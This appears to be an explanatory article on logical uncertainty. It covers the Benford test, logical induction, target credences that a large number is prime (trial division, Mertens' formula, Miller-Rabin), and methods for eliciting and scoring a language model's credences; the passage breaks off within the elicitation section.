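# How language models judge primes, distant digits and program outputs they have not computed

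## Uncertainty about facts that calculation would settle

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a fact that logic or calculation already fixes but that the reasoner has not worked out. The usual example is a remote digit of pi, such as the 10^100th decimal digit. Nobody has the computing power to find that digit, and most people who had to bet on it would give a 7 a chance of about one in ten. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have asked since at least 1950 what such a probability can mean and how a reasoner with limited time should choose it. The question is now a practical one for language models, the AI systems that produce text. A tester can ask a model whether a large number is prime, what a far digit of pi is or what a program will print, and then compare the model's credence (its degree of belief, from 0 to 1) with the credence that a reasoner with the same resources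 ought to have.

Arbital's *Probability interpretations*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia, examines what "one in ten" means for the 98,765th digit. That position is not a random draw, so its digit has no 10% tendency to be a 0, and anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same digit. A machine that picked positions at random would hit a 0 about 10% of the time, but that frequency describes the machine. This leaves the subjective reading, in which the 10% describes the reasoner's own ignorance.

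Uncertainty about a fact that calculation would settle differs from everyday uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. Someone who knows the program may be unsure of the output because the input came from a coin toss they did not see, and then only looking at the coin will help. Or they may be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, and they have not calculated it themselves. In that case, they can and should change their credence by thinking, without any new observation.

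### Logical omniscience

The standard rules of probability do not allow uncertainty about a digit. Under these rules, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. That claim follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies it in the logician's sense: no consistent state of affairs makes 1 + 1 = 2 true and the claim false. A reasoner who follows the rule must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the reasoner must give the claim a probability of zero. This requirement, that a reasoner already be certain of everything that follows from what it knows, is called logical omniscience.

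Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, reaches the same conclusion from another rule, that logically equivalent statements must have equal probability. Every provable statement is equivalent to a trivial truth, so it must have probability 1. Reasoners who obey the rules may still disagree about statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute, but the axioms determine every digit of pi.

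The usual defence of the rules of probability is the Dutch book argument. A person whose credences break the rules will accept some combination of bets that loses money whatever happens. This standard is too demanding for arithmetic. A bookmaker who has calculated a digit can always win money from someone who has not, but this shows only that the bookmaker has done more arithmetic.

Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the subjective theory of probability, complained in 1967 that a person who had to risk money on a remote digit of pi could comply with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He wanted a theory that allowed for the effort of thinking, but doubted that one was possible without paradox.

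Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, ask how to represent uncertainty so that one can learn just by thinking or computing. They discuss two older replies. One drops the requirement that a reasoner with credences in some claims also have credences in every logical combination of them. The other uses the statistician I. J. Good's character the Statistician's Stooge, who withholds part of the evidence from the statistician. The digit then becomes an ordinary unknown quantity, but the reasoner is no longer using all the evidence. They propose instead accepting that a credence of 10% is incoherent and measuring how incoherent it is, by comparing the loss a bookmaker can guarantee with the size of the bets.

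Suppose the digit is a 7, and a reasoner who gives that a 10% probability sells, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7. The reasoner faces a sure loss of 90 cents. More calculation can reduce that loss, so in this sense thinking improves the reasoner's position. But a reasoner who had said 50% for no reason would have lost only 50 cents. On a single bet, the sure loss is the distance between the stated probability and the truth, so it gives no reason to prefer 10% to a lucky guess. Any argument for 10% has to consider other digits too.

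### The Benford test

In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) turned that idea into a pass-or-fail test. The test's questions are about numbers of the form 3↑ⁿ3, where n is the number of arrows and each extra arrow means repeating the previous operation. With one arrow the number is 3³, or 27. With two it is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. With three it is a tower of exponents containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes, and the authors think it unlikely that anyone will ever know its first digit.

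The first digits of the powers of 3 provably follow Benford's law, under which the leading digit is d with frequency log10(1 + 1/d). The frequency of a leading 1 is therefore log10(2), or about 0.30103. Someone who must answer quickly can hardly do better than to give a probability of 0.301 that the digit is 1.

Formally, the Benford test uses a list of all the sentences of set theory, in which s_n is the position of the sentence "The first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1". A program M receives a position N and must return a probability M(N) for the sentence at that position, within a time limit that depends on N. The program passes if M(s_n) tends to log10(2) as n goes to infinity. The time limit can be enormous, but it is a fixed function of N, and the numbers 3↑ⁿ3 eventually outgrow it.

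A programmer can easily pass this test by writing 0.30103 into the program. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge this and want a program that passes "in a natural way", by finding the number itself. They also point out that the long-run frequency alone does not make 0.301 the right answer. If the first digit were a 1 exactly when n left a remainder of 1, 4 or 7 on division by 10, the frequency would be 0.3, but a quick reasoner who noticed the rule should give a probability of 1 or 0 each time.

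So 0.301 is right only if no fast program can select a part of the sequence in which the claim is true more often, or less often, than in the whole. A sequence with this property is an irreducible pattern. The formal definition allows for chance variation. If a program of k bits selects members of the sequence within the time limit, the share of true claims among the first m it selects must differ from p by less than c·k·√(log log m)/√m, where c is the same constant for all programs and all m ≥ 3. Leaving c and k aside, the allowance is about 0.12 after a hundred selected claims and about 0.0016 after a million. The allowance grows with k because a longer program can have more exceptions written into it. Flips of a biased coin would satisfy the definition with probability 1, and no fast program can distinguish an irreducible pattern from such flips.

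Nobody has proved that the first digits of 3↑ⁿ3 form an irreducible pattern, but the paper assumes they do. It then defines a generalised test, in which a program must converge to the right probability p on every irreducible pattern, so hard-coding one constant isn't enough to pass. The paper also gives an algorithm that passes. Roughly, the algorithm considers short programs that sort sentences into classes, checks how often the already decided sentences in a class turned out true, and picks the probability least contradicted by other ways of sorting.

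The distinction between recalling a probability and estimating it also applies to language models. Asked how likely a leading digit is to be 1, a model trained on text about Benford's law may answer "30.1%" from memory, which is closer to a constant in a program than to an estimate. To observe estimation, a researcher has to ask about claims whose frequency is not stated in the training text.

### Logical induction

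The Benford test covers only claims that behave like coin flips. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a broader standard, the logical induction criterion, which treats credences as prices in a market. Each sentence has a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. A credence of 0.75 means that the reasoner will buy or sell that share today at 75 cents. A slow theorem prover adds to a stock of proved sentences day by day, while traders watch the prices and place orders. A trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to compute its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

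A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay above some floor while its possible gains grow without limit. Possible losses and gains are those consistent with what the prover has established so far. For example, if the market priced 1 + 1 = 2 at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day and, once the statement was proved, make a certain profit of 50 cents on each new share.

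This weakens the Dutch book argument's demands so that a limited reasoner can meet them. A bookmaker who has spent a year computing one digit of pi can still win one bet, but there must be no strategy that takes little computation and wins repeatedly.

The authors prove that such markets exist by constructing one. Their program lists all the efficiently computable traders and pools them into one, giving less weight to those further down the list. On day n it searches for prices at which the pooled trader gains at most 2^−n dollars whatever turns out to be true, so that the total gain never reaches one dollar. For such prices to exist, the traders' orders must change gradually as prices change. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, list twelve properties that they say a logical inductor has. The criterion directly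 targets only two of these, that a program can compute the credences and that nobody can exploit them in practice, and the other ten follow.

A sequence of claims that are easy to write down but hard to decide is pseudorandom with frequency p if the long-run share of true claims is p in every subsequence that an efficient method can pick out, even using the market's own prices. For such a sequence, the price of the nth claim on day n tends to p. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this with a trader who buys whenever the price falls clearly below p. A share p of those purchases pays out, so the trader makes a small average profit on each one, and its total profit grows without limit, which the criterion forbids. Their example is the claim that a digit of pi is a 7, at positions that grow too fast for anyone to compute the digits in time. The price settles near 10 cents and stays there until the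 prover reaches the digit.

This result, too, holds if no efficient method predicts those digits. Yuan noted in 2016 that even the normality of pi was a wide open problem. A number is normal, roughly, if all digits and all blocks of digits appear equally often in the long run.

### Targets for a finite test

Neither standard can grade a language model, because both concern only the limit, and no finite list of answers from an experiment can satisfy or violate either one. A program could answer 0.99 to the first billion questions of the Benford test and still pass if its later answers tended to log10(2). Similarly, a logical inductor provably remains one if every price on day 23 is set to zero. The theorems also put no useful bound on how long the prices take to become sensible, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

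In *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, MacFie (2017) describes what a finite standard needs. One must choose a population of questions, fix a limit on computing, and compare methods by their average result under a scoring rule, a formula on which honest credences do best on average. A single question is not enough because the best answer to it is the truth, which can be written into a program. The standard uses average results because, if methods were judged by their worst case, a method that cannot solve the problem exactly would do best by answering 1/2 to everything.

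The target credence in a finite test is the credence that a reasoner with a stated computing budget and stated knowledge ought to have. In MacFie's example, learning only that a far digit of pi is odd raises the target credence that it is a 7 from 10% to 20%. A reasoner who cannot tell the cases apart should give the base rate, the share of cases in the tested population for which the claim is true. Yuan gives 1/ln N as a reasonable credence that a large number N is prime when nobody has tried to divide it by anything.

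MacFie quotes an old objection from the logician Gottlob Frege, who held that numbers make poor ground for induction because they lack the uniformity of other subject matter. Each number has its own properties, so a set of them is not a sample of interchangeable cases. The objection has force. For example, a seven-digit number ending in 3 belongs to the seven-digit numbers, the odd ones among them and those ending in 3, and the share of primes differs among these classes. MacFie accepts that the choice of class is partly subjective. A test's target is therefore arbitrary unless the test states which population the questions come from and which features the reasoner can be expected to use.

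A finite test also needs the notion of calibration. A reasoner is calibrated if about 30% of the claims it gives 30% are true, and likewise for other probabilities. A reasoner can be calibrated without knowing anything about any particular digit, for example by giving 10% to every claim that "this digit is a 7". Garrabrant and colleagues add that a reasoner can cheat by giving 80% to some claims it is sure of when too few of its other 80% claims have been true.

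They also show that a good reasoner can look badly calibrated. In their example, the claims come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each block has its own distant digit of pi, and its claims are all true if that digit is even and all false if it is odd. The right credence is 50% for every claim, but each block is so much larger than all the earlier ones together that the share of claims that are true keeps swinging between high and low. The same can happen in a small experiment, where a thousand questions that all depend on one hidden fact give about as much evidence about calibration as one question.

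Digits, primes and program outputs suit such tests well. Ordinary software can check the answers, whereas a famous conjecture may stay open for generations. Testers can generate unlimited new cases, including numbers and programs that appear in no training text. They can also adjust the difficulty through the length of the numbers, the position of the digits or the number of steps a program runs. A good question has an answer that the tester can compute but the model cannot. The 10^100th digit of pi is unsuitable because nobody could check the answer.

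The target probability is easier to find for digits and primes than for program outputs. For any given digit value it is 10%, assuming distant digits behave like random ones. For primality, it comes from the well-understood density of primes. No general law of this kind covers program outputs, so the tester has to run a large sample of programs and count how often each output occurs.

### The computing budget of a language model

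A language model reads and writes text in tokens, chunks such as a short word or one to three digits. A long number therefore usually becomes several tokens, split at points that have nothing to do with arithmetic. To produce a token, the model makes a forward pass, one run of its network over the text so far. The pass goes through a fixed series of layers and gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts the next pass.

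For a given length of text, a forward pass does the same amount of calculation whether the question is easy or hard, which makes language models a natural subject for theories of limited reasoning. Deciding by trial division whether a twelve-digit number is prime can require trying all 78,498 primes below a million. A computer does this in a moment. A network with perhaps a hundred layers cannot do that many divisions one after another in a single pass, though it may manage some simple checks in parallel. When a model gives a direct answer, replying at once without written steps or tools, it is limited to about one forward pass of computation.

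Writing out steps raises a model's computation budget. Each token takes another pass, and later passes can read what earlier ones wrote, so the model can use the text as scratch paper for remainders, carries or the current values of a program's variables. A traced answer comes after such steps, still without tools. The difference between direct and traced answers to the same question roughly measures the effect of the extra calculation. Many current models write long reasoning by default, often where the user can't see it, so a tester who wants direct answers has to turn this off or make the model answer first. Otherwise the tester won't know the budget, and therefore won't know the target.

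Both stages of training also affect a model's credences. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The penalty at each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. If the network cannot tell which digit comes next, it minimizes its average penalty by giving each digit a probability equal to its frequency in similar places, which is a reason to hope for sensible credences. But these are frequencies in text, and people probably write about primes far more often than the share of primes among large numbers would warrant. They also copy out the opening digits of pi far more often than the later ones. In post-training, developers train the network further on examples of good replies and on rewards from human ratings or automatic checks. This can move its probabilities away from the frequencies it learned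 in pretraining, so a model may give different credences for the same claim before and after post-training.

Tools have to be off throughout. A model that can run code will compute the digit or test whether the number is prime, and its answer then shows only that it can write a short program.

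## Working out the right credence that a number is prime

A reasoner that knows only the size of a large number should start from the density of primes at that size. By the prime number theorem, which Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved in 1896, the number of primes below x is roughly x/ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm, and about one in every ln n whole numbers near a large number n is prime. For n near 10^12, ln n is 27.63, so the target credence is 1/27.63, or 3.6%.

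Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, describes a practical use of this figure. Software that makes encryption keys draws large random numbers until it finds a prime, and its designers can use the theorem to estimate how many draws that will take. For numbers of 1,024 binary digits, ln n is about 710, so the search takes about 710 draws on average, or half that if the software skips even numbers. The post also gives the function Li(x), the integral of 1/ln t from 2 to x, which estimates the number of primes below x more accurately than x/ln x. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below 10^12. For that range, x/ln x is almost 4% too low, while Li(x) is too high by about 38,000, or one part in a million.

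The choice between the two formulas changes the base rate slightly. A tester who draws evenly from all numbers below 10^12 should use 3.76%. The rate is 3.72% for twelve-digit numbers alone and 3.62% right at 10^12, because larger numbers are less often prime. The gap is wider for small numbers. Of the numbers below 1,000, 16.8% are prime, while 1/ln 1,000 gives 14.5%.

Whether a number is prime is not random, but a random model can estimate how many primes there are. In the version of the Riemann hypothesis that Aaronson (2026) gives non-specialists in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the number of primes up to n is very close to what it would be if each whole number x had an independent chance of 1/ln x of being prime, with a discrepancy of at most about √n, ignoring logarithmic factors. The model is too crude for individual numbers, because one of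 any two consecutive whole numbers above 3 is even and therefore not prime. A reasoner that can do a little arithmetic should use facts like this.

### Dividing by small primes

The easiest check is whether the last digit is odd. Half of all numbers are odd, and so is every prime above 2, so learning that a number is odd doubles the credence that it is prime, to 7.2%. The same reasoning works for any small prime p. A share (p−1)/p of all numbers are not divisible by p, and these include every prime larger than p. So a reasoner that finds that p does not divide n should multiply its credence by p/(p−1). If p does divide n, the credence drops to zero.

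| What the reasoner has found out | Multiply by | Target credence near 10^12 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the size of n | | 3.6% |
| n is odd | 2 | 7.2% |
| n does not end in 5 | 5/4 | 9.0% |
| 3 does not divide n | 3/2 | 13.6% |
| 7 does not divide n | 7/6 | 15.8% |
| None of the 25 primes below 100 divides n | 8.31 in all | 30% |

Checking divisibility by 2 or 5 takes only the last digit, and checking divisibility by 3 takes the sum of the digits. From 7 onwards, the reasoner has to do something like long division. Before the check for 3, the credence is 9.0%. The check raises it to 13.6% two times in three and lowers it to zero one time in three, so the average is still 9.0%. A reasoner that expected a check to raise its credence on average should already have raised it.

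A formula that Franz Mertens proved in 1874 saves multiplying the 25 fractions by hand. The product of p/(p−1) over all primes p up to a bound y is approximately e^γ · ln y, where γ is Euler's constant, 0.5772, and e^γ is 1.781. At y = 100 the formula gives 8.20, while the true product is 8.31. If no prime up to y divides n, the target credence that n is prime is therefore about 1.781 · ln y / ln n.

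Squaring the bound y doubles the credence, but the number of divisions grows much faster. There are 25 primes below 100 and 1,229 below 10,000, so raising the credence from 30% to about 59% takes some 1,200 more divisions.

The formula becomes inaccurate as y approaches √n. Every composite number near 10^12 has a prime factor no larger than about a million, so a number that is not divisible by any prime up to its square root is certainly prime. But at y = √n the formula gives a probability of 1.781/2, or about 0.89, for every n.

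The error comes from multiplying the factors together, which treats divisibility by one prime as independent of divisibility by another. This is exactly or nearly true for small primes. Exactly one in every six consecutive numbers is divisible by both 2 and 3, as independence predicts. But a number near 10^12 can have only a few large prime factors, so large primes share fewer multiples than independence predicts and together rule out more numbers. If divisibility were independent, 4.06% of numbers near 10^12 would have no prime factor up to a million. The numbers that actually have none are the primes, and they make up 3.62%, which is 0.89 times the prediction.

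This error is still small after division by all primes up to 10,000, the cube root of 10^12. The numbers that survive are primes and products of exactly two primes, because three factors above 10,000 would multiply to more than 10^12. Counting both kinds shows that 59.1% of the survivors are prime, while Mertens' formula gives 59.4%. A tester can therefore use the formula safely up to the cube root but should not use it near the square root.

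### The Miller-Rabin test

With more computation available, the Miller-Rabin test is a better choice than dividing by primes. It is the standard method, and it can show that a number is composite without finding any of its factors. Michael Rabin published it in 1980 as a randomised version of an earlier test by Gary Miller.

The test relies on two facts about a prime n. First, if a is not a multiple of n, then a^(n−1) has a residue of 1 modulo n. Second, the only residues whose square is 1 modulo n are 1 and n−1. To test an odd number n, the reasoner writes n−1 as 2^s · d with d odd, picks a random base a between 2 and n−2, and computes the residue of a^d modulo n. If it is 1 or n−1, n passes the round. Otherwise, the reasoner repeatedly squares the residue modulo n, up to s−1 times, and n passes if any result is n−1. If none is, n is certainly composite.

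The number 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, satisfies the first fact for every base that shares no factor with it, so a test that used only that fact would usually not reveal that it is composite. The exponent 560 is 2^4 × 35. With base 2, 2^35 is 263 modulo 561, and repeated squaring gives 166, then 67, then 1. Since 67 is neither 1 nor 560 but its square is 1 modulo 561, 561 cannot be prime.

A prime always passes the Miller–Rabin test. Rabin proved that a composite passes for at most a quarter of the possible bases, and the reasoner can use this bound to update by Bayes' rule. Suppose that n is near 10^12 and has no prime factor below 100, so the credence that it is prime is 30%. After n passes one round, the credence is at least 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.25), or about 63%. Each further round it passes cuts the odds against primality by at least a factor of four, and after ten rounds the credence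 is above 99.999%.

The bound of a quarter limits how often a composite passes a round. The credence that a number is prime after it passes also depends on how common primes were to begin with. If n is known only to be odd, that credence starts at 7.2%, and by this calculation one passed round guarantees only that it is at least 24%. It is easy to misread the quarter as the chance that a number that has passed is composite, which would suggest 75%.

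For a number drawn at random, however, 75% is still a safe minimum, though for a different reason. Damgård, Landrock and Pomerance (1993), in *Average case error estimates for the strong probable prime test*, studied a procedure that draws odd numbers of k binary digits at random, tests each one for t rounds with random bases, and outputs the first number to pass every round. They showed that when k is at least 51, the probability that the output is composite is at most 4^−t. This probability already takes the scarcity of primes into account. *Further investigations with the strong probable prime test* extended the bound to every k of at least 2, which covers numbers near 10^12 (40 binary digits).

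Composites outnumber primes by about thirteen to one among odd numbers of that size, so the bound holds only if the average composite passes a round less than 3% of the time. Composites that pass nearly a quarter of the time are rare and have a special form, such as the product of two primes p and 2p−1.

Even 3% is an overestimate. Only 22,407 composites below 10^12 pass a round with base 2, compared with 37.6 billion primes, so if a random odd number from that range passes, the credence that it is prime should be above 99.9999%. The smallest composite that passes with all of the bases 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 is 2,152,302,898,747, so any smaller number that passes all five rounds is certainly prime.

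Each round of the Miller-Rabin test on a number near 10^12 takes about forty squarings, each followed by a division to keep the residue small. These operations are harder than dividing by a two-digit prime, but forty of them give much stronger evidence than 25 small divisions, which lead to a credence of 30%. After similar effort, a reasoner that knows the test should therefore reach a very different credence from one that has never heard of it.

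### Miller's test, AKS and the proof of November 2026

Miller's original test, from the mid-1970s, tried every base up to a limit and declared n prime if n passed them all. It used no random numbers. Miller had to assume the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which is unproved, to justify the limit.

A Dirichlet L-function is an infinite sum that gives each whole number a weight according to its residue modulo some fixed number. Modulo 4, numbers with residue 1 get the weight +1, those with residue 3 get −1 and even numbers get 0, so the sum is 1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + …. The hypothesis concerns the values of s at which such a function is zero. It implies that primes are spread very evenly over the possible residues. In outline, if a composite passed the test with every small base, we could choose weights that equal 1 at every small number but not at every larger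 one. The small primes would then be spread much less evenly than the hypothesis allows. Eric Bach later showed that, under the hypothesis, every odd composite n fails the test for some base below 2(ln n)^2.

Near 10^12 that limit is about 1,527 bases, which makes the test slower than using only the bases 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11. The test is more useful for large numbers, because the limit for a 300-digit number is still under a million, whereas trial division would have to go up to 10^150.

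On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of both the Riemann hypothesis and the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the ordinary hypothesis. That hypothesis covers only the simplest L-function, so it is too weak to support Miller's test. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a check that includes the generalized hypothesis. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checker found no errors.

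Miller's test therefore now proves primality without any unproved assumption. A fast test that does this has existed since 2002, when Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found the AKS test. AKS needs neither random numbers nor an unproved hypothesis, and its running time grows only as a fixed power of the number of digits. It uses the fact that, if a and n have no common factor, (x + a)^n and x^n + a have the same coefficients modulo n exactly when n is prime. Writing out all the coefficients would take far too long, so the test compares only the remainders after division by x^r − 1, for a suitable small r and a limited number of values of a. Miller's test is simpler and faster, taking time proportional to roughly the fourth power of the number of digits, compared with roughly the sixth power for the best versions of AKS.

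Key Material describes the effect on cryptography as "nothing at all". The effect on credences is also small, but it shows how someone can learn by calculation alone. Suppose that in October 2026 someone was 95% sure of the generalized hypothesis and had a 300-digit number that had passed with every base up to Miller's limit. From Miller's argument alone, they could be at least 95% sure that the number was prime, and the many passed rounds should have made them much surer. A month later they could be certain, though nobody had done any further work on the number.

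### How the number was chosen

The figures so far assume a number drawn at random, but people who ask whether a number is prime have seldom chosen it that way. The smallest prime above 10^12 is 1,000,000,000,039, and a programmer who needs a prime of about that size may well pick it. Someone who sees this number in a program should be much more than 3.6%, or even 30%, confident that it is prime, since there is little other reason to write it there.

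The correction is easiest to make in odds, the probability of a prime divided by the probability of a composite. The reasoner multiplies the odds by how many times more likely a question is to feature a given prime than a given composite. If that ratio were ten, for example, a credence of 3.6% would become 27%, and one of 30% would become 81%. The ratio depends on what people find worth asking, so nobody can calculate it from number theory. For a question in ordinary conversation, it is probably the largest unknown in the calculation.

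In an experiment, the tester decides the ratio of primes to composites. Many test sets contain equal numbers of each, which near 10^12 multiplies the odds that a number is prime by 26.6. The same multiplier applies after each divisibility check. For an odd number not divisible by 3 or 5, the right credence rises from 13.6% to 81%, and for a number not divisible by any prime below 100, it rises from 30% to 92%. These figures hold if the tester draws the composites from all composites of that size. If the tester accepts only composites with no factor below 100, dividing by small primes provides no information and the right credence remains 50%. Two experiments that each use half primes and half composites can therefore have very different right answers to the same question. It is unfair to fault a model for missing either answer if it has no information about how the tester chose the numbers,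 so the question should include the selection method.

Selection matters even more if the person choosing the number wants to mislead. Einsele and Paterson (2023), in *Average Case Error Estimates of the Strong Lucas Test*, distinguish adversarial from random inputs for another primality test that cryptographers use. An adversary can supply a composite that has a high probability of passing, so only a worst-case bound gives protection, while numbers drawn at random lead to far fewer errors. The same is true of Miller-Rabin. An adversary who knows that a reasoner always starts with base 2 can choose 2,047 (23 × 89), a composite that passes with that base. Choosing bases at random restores the bound of a quarter per round, but not the much lower average error rates, which depend on n being chosen at random.

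The form of a number can also change the right credence, even when nobody has selected the number. Yuan mentions an argument by Kent Boklan and John Conway about Fermat numbers, which have the form 2^(2^k) + 1. The first five (3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537) are prime, and nobody has found another. Each Fermat number is roughly the square of the one before, so the credence 1/ln n halves at every step, and the sum of these credences over all the undecided ones is tiny. A careful estimate also has to allow for the fact that, from k = 2 onwards, every prime factor of a Fermat number is 1 modulo 2^(k+2), which rules out all the small primes. This raises the chance that each Fermat number is prime, but the sum remains small.

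### Whether there is a single right credence

Because a single number has so many possible target credences, someone might object that none of them is right. The number is either prime or not, and the standard rules of probability require the reasoner to know which.

Haim Gaifman, a logician and philosopher, answered this in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004). He holds that rational people must believe what they know follows from their other beliefs, or revise those beliefs, but need not believe consequences they have no means of reaching. In his formal version, a reasoner has credences for a limited set of sentences, and those credences have to respect only the logical connections within that set. As the reasoner deduces more, the set grows and some credences have to change.

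Gaifman's example is 2^67 − 1, a 21-digit number that the French friar Marin Mersenne listed as prime in 1644. Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that it is composite, and Frank Cole gave its factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287, in 1903. Gaifman compares Mersenne's mistake to a false belief about a distant island. Few deductions known at the time connected the mistaken belief with anything else, so Mersenne could be wrong about this number and still hold sound beliefs about other primes.

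The methods above suggest what credence Mersenne could have had that 2^67 − 1 is prime. A random number of that size has a 2.2% chance of being prime. But every prime factor of 2^67 − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 134, so the smallest possible factor is 269. Someone who knew this could apply the correction for all smaller primes without doing any divisions, and would arrive at roughly 20%, which is still too low to justify listing the number as prime.

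Gaifman's account is about what a limited reasoner ought to believe, so its failure to describe how people go wrong does not count against it. A ten-year-old learning algebra either solves an equation or makes an error by applying the wrong rule, and little in this resembles a graded credence. A more serious objection is that consistency within a small set of sentences allows too many credences. If the set contains "n is prime" and nothing connected with it, any credence between 0 and 1 is allowed, so the 3.6% has to come from something else.

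One proposal, discussed on an online forum, is to fill this gap with the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and the principle is to choose the most spread-out distribution that fits the known facts, to avoid assuming anything more. In the proposal, the reasoner treats "prime" as a bare label and knows a few consequences of the axioms of arithmetic, but not the axioms themselves. If it knows only the density of primes around n, maximum entropy gives each number there an independent 1/ln n chance of being prime. If it also knows that half of all numbers are odd and that all large primes are odd, the chance doubles for odd numbers. The motivation is speed. A robot that must pick out the primes from a stream of large numbers in a timed game will run out of time if it works everything out from the axioms, but will do well with a few well-chosen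 facts.

Participants objected that a theorem about the long-run density of primes does not rigorously give the probability that one particular number is prime, and that 1/ln n is greater than 1 when n is 2. Stating the density as the share of primes in a definite range of numbers, as a test set does anyway, removes this problem.

Another weakness is that, even with arithmetic hidden, the reasoner must give probability 1 to every tautology, including those built from thousands of simple statements. No known method can recognise all of these quickly. Gaifman's restriction to a limited set of sentences helps because the reasoner's probabilities no longer have to be consistent with logical connections it cannot work out.

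The most serious objection is that a reasoner with too few facts can become certain of something false. For example, there are about N² pairs of positive whole numbers x and y up to some large N, and a number as large as x³ + y³ has roughly a 1/N² chance of being a cube. A reasoner that treats cubes as randomly scattered should therefore expect about the same number of new solutions to x³ + y³ = z³ each time N doubles, and so infinitely many in total. Leonhard Euler's work in the eighteenth century showed that there are none. The defence is that probabilistic estimates work only where the numbers have no relevant structure beyond what the reasoner has allowed for, and cubes do have such structure. This is reasonable, but it means that the principle of maximum entropy is not enough on its own to check the estimate.

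For numbers of ordinary size, a tester can check the right credence by counting the primes in the class of numbers that the reasoner cannot tell apart. But two reasoners allowed the same amount of computation may sort numbers into different classes. Suppose both see that a number near 10^12 is odd and does not end in 5, and each has time for one division. A reasoner that finds the number is not divisible by 3 should have a credence of 13.6%, while one that finds it is not divisible by 7 should have a credence of 10.6%. Both can be perfectly calibrated over many questions, but the one that divides by 3 will score better on average because its check rules out more composites.

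## Eliciting a credence from a model and scoring it

After working out the target credence for a question, a tester has to measure the model's own credence. The five common methods are to read the probability of the answer token, count the answers in repeated samples, ask the model for a number, find the payout at which it switches between two bets, and train a separate program to read its internal activations. These methods often give different results for the same model and question, so a report of a model's credence should always name the method.

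### Five methods

To use token probabilities, the tester asks "Is this number prime?" and looks up the probability of "Yes" as the next token. But several tokens can express the same answer, so the credence depends on how the tester counts them. Suppose the model gives 12% to "Yes", 3% to "yes", 70% to "No", 5% to "no" and 10% to "The", which could begin either answer. The credence could be 12% if the tester counts only "Yes", 15% if they count both spellings, or 16.7% if they also divide by the 90% that went to clear answers.

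*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's credence as the probability of all replies that assent divided by the probability of all replies that assent or dissent. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) objects that this ignores replies such as "probably" and "unlikely", which also express an attitude to the claim. Nobody knows how to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Token probabilities also change when the tester rewords the question, and there is no special reason to treat any one wording as the right one. If the answers are lettered options, a model may favour one letter or position regardless of which answer is there, so the tester should ask in both orders and average the results.

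Simple software errors can do more damage than any of this. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, had to discard a first run because the letter for one answer option was also the first token of the Russian word for "true", which inverted the answers. The run had still passed a check that most of the probability went to permitted answers.

Repeated sampling does not require access to token probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide. The tester asks the same question in many separate conversations and counts the answers. For one-word direct answers, the share of "Yes" slowly approaches the token probability as the number of samples grows. If that probability is 7.2%, 50 samples contain three or four "Yes" answers on average, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Reducing the error to one point takes about 670 samples.

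The share also depends on the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the software picks a token. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. At 0.5, a 30% chance of "Yes" against 70% for "No" becomes 16%, and at 0 the software always picks "No". Keeling and Street regard a temperature of 1, with no unlikely tokens cut off, as the least arbitrary choice. They add that nobody has explained why the variation between samples should reveal a degree of belief. The difficulty is greater for traced answers, because a model that makes an arithmetic slip in one run out of five may be certain of its answer in every run.

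The easiest way to elicit a credence is to ask the model for a number. The reply is a sample, so it can change from one run to the next, and it may imitate how people talk about confidence. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) compared a model's stated choice probabilities with those implied by its token probabilities when it chose, and found that they gave markedly different demand curves. Stated numbers are also coarse. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that on one set of questions, 91.4% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% from models that reason at length before answering. About 2.2% of 20-digit numbers are prime, and a model that rounded this rate to the nearest 5% would report 0%.

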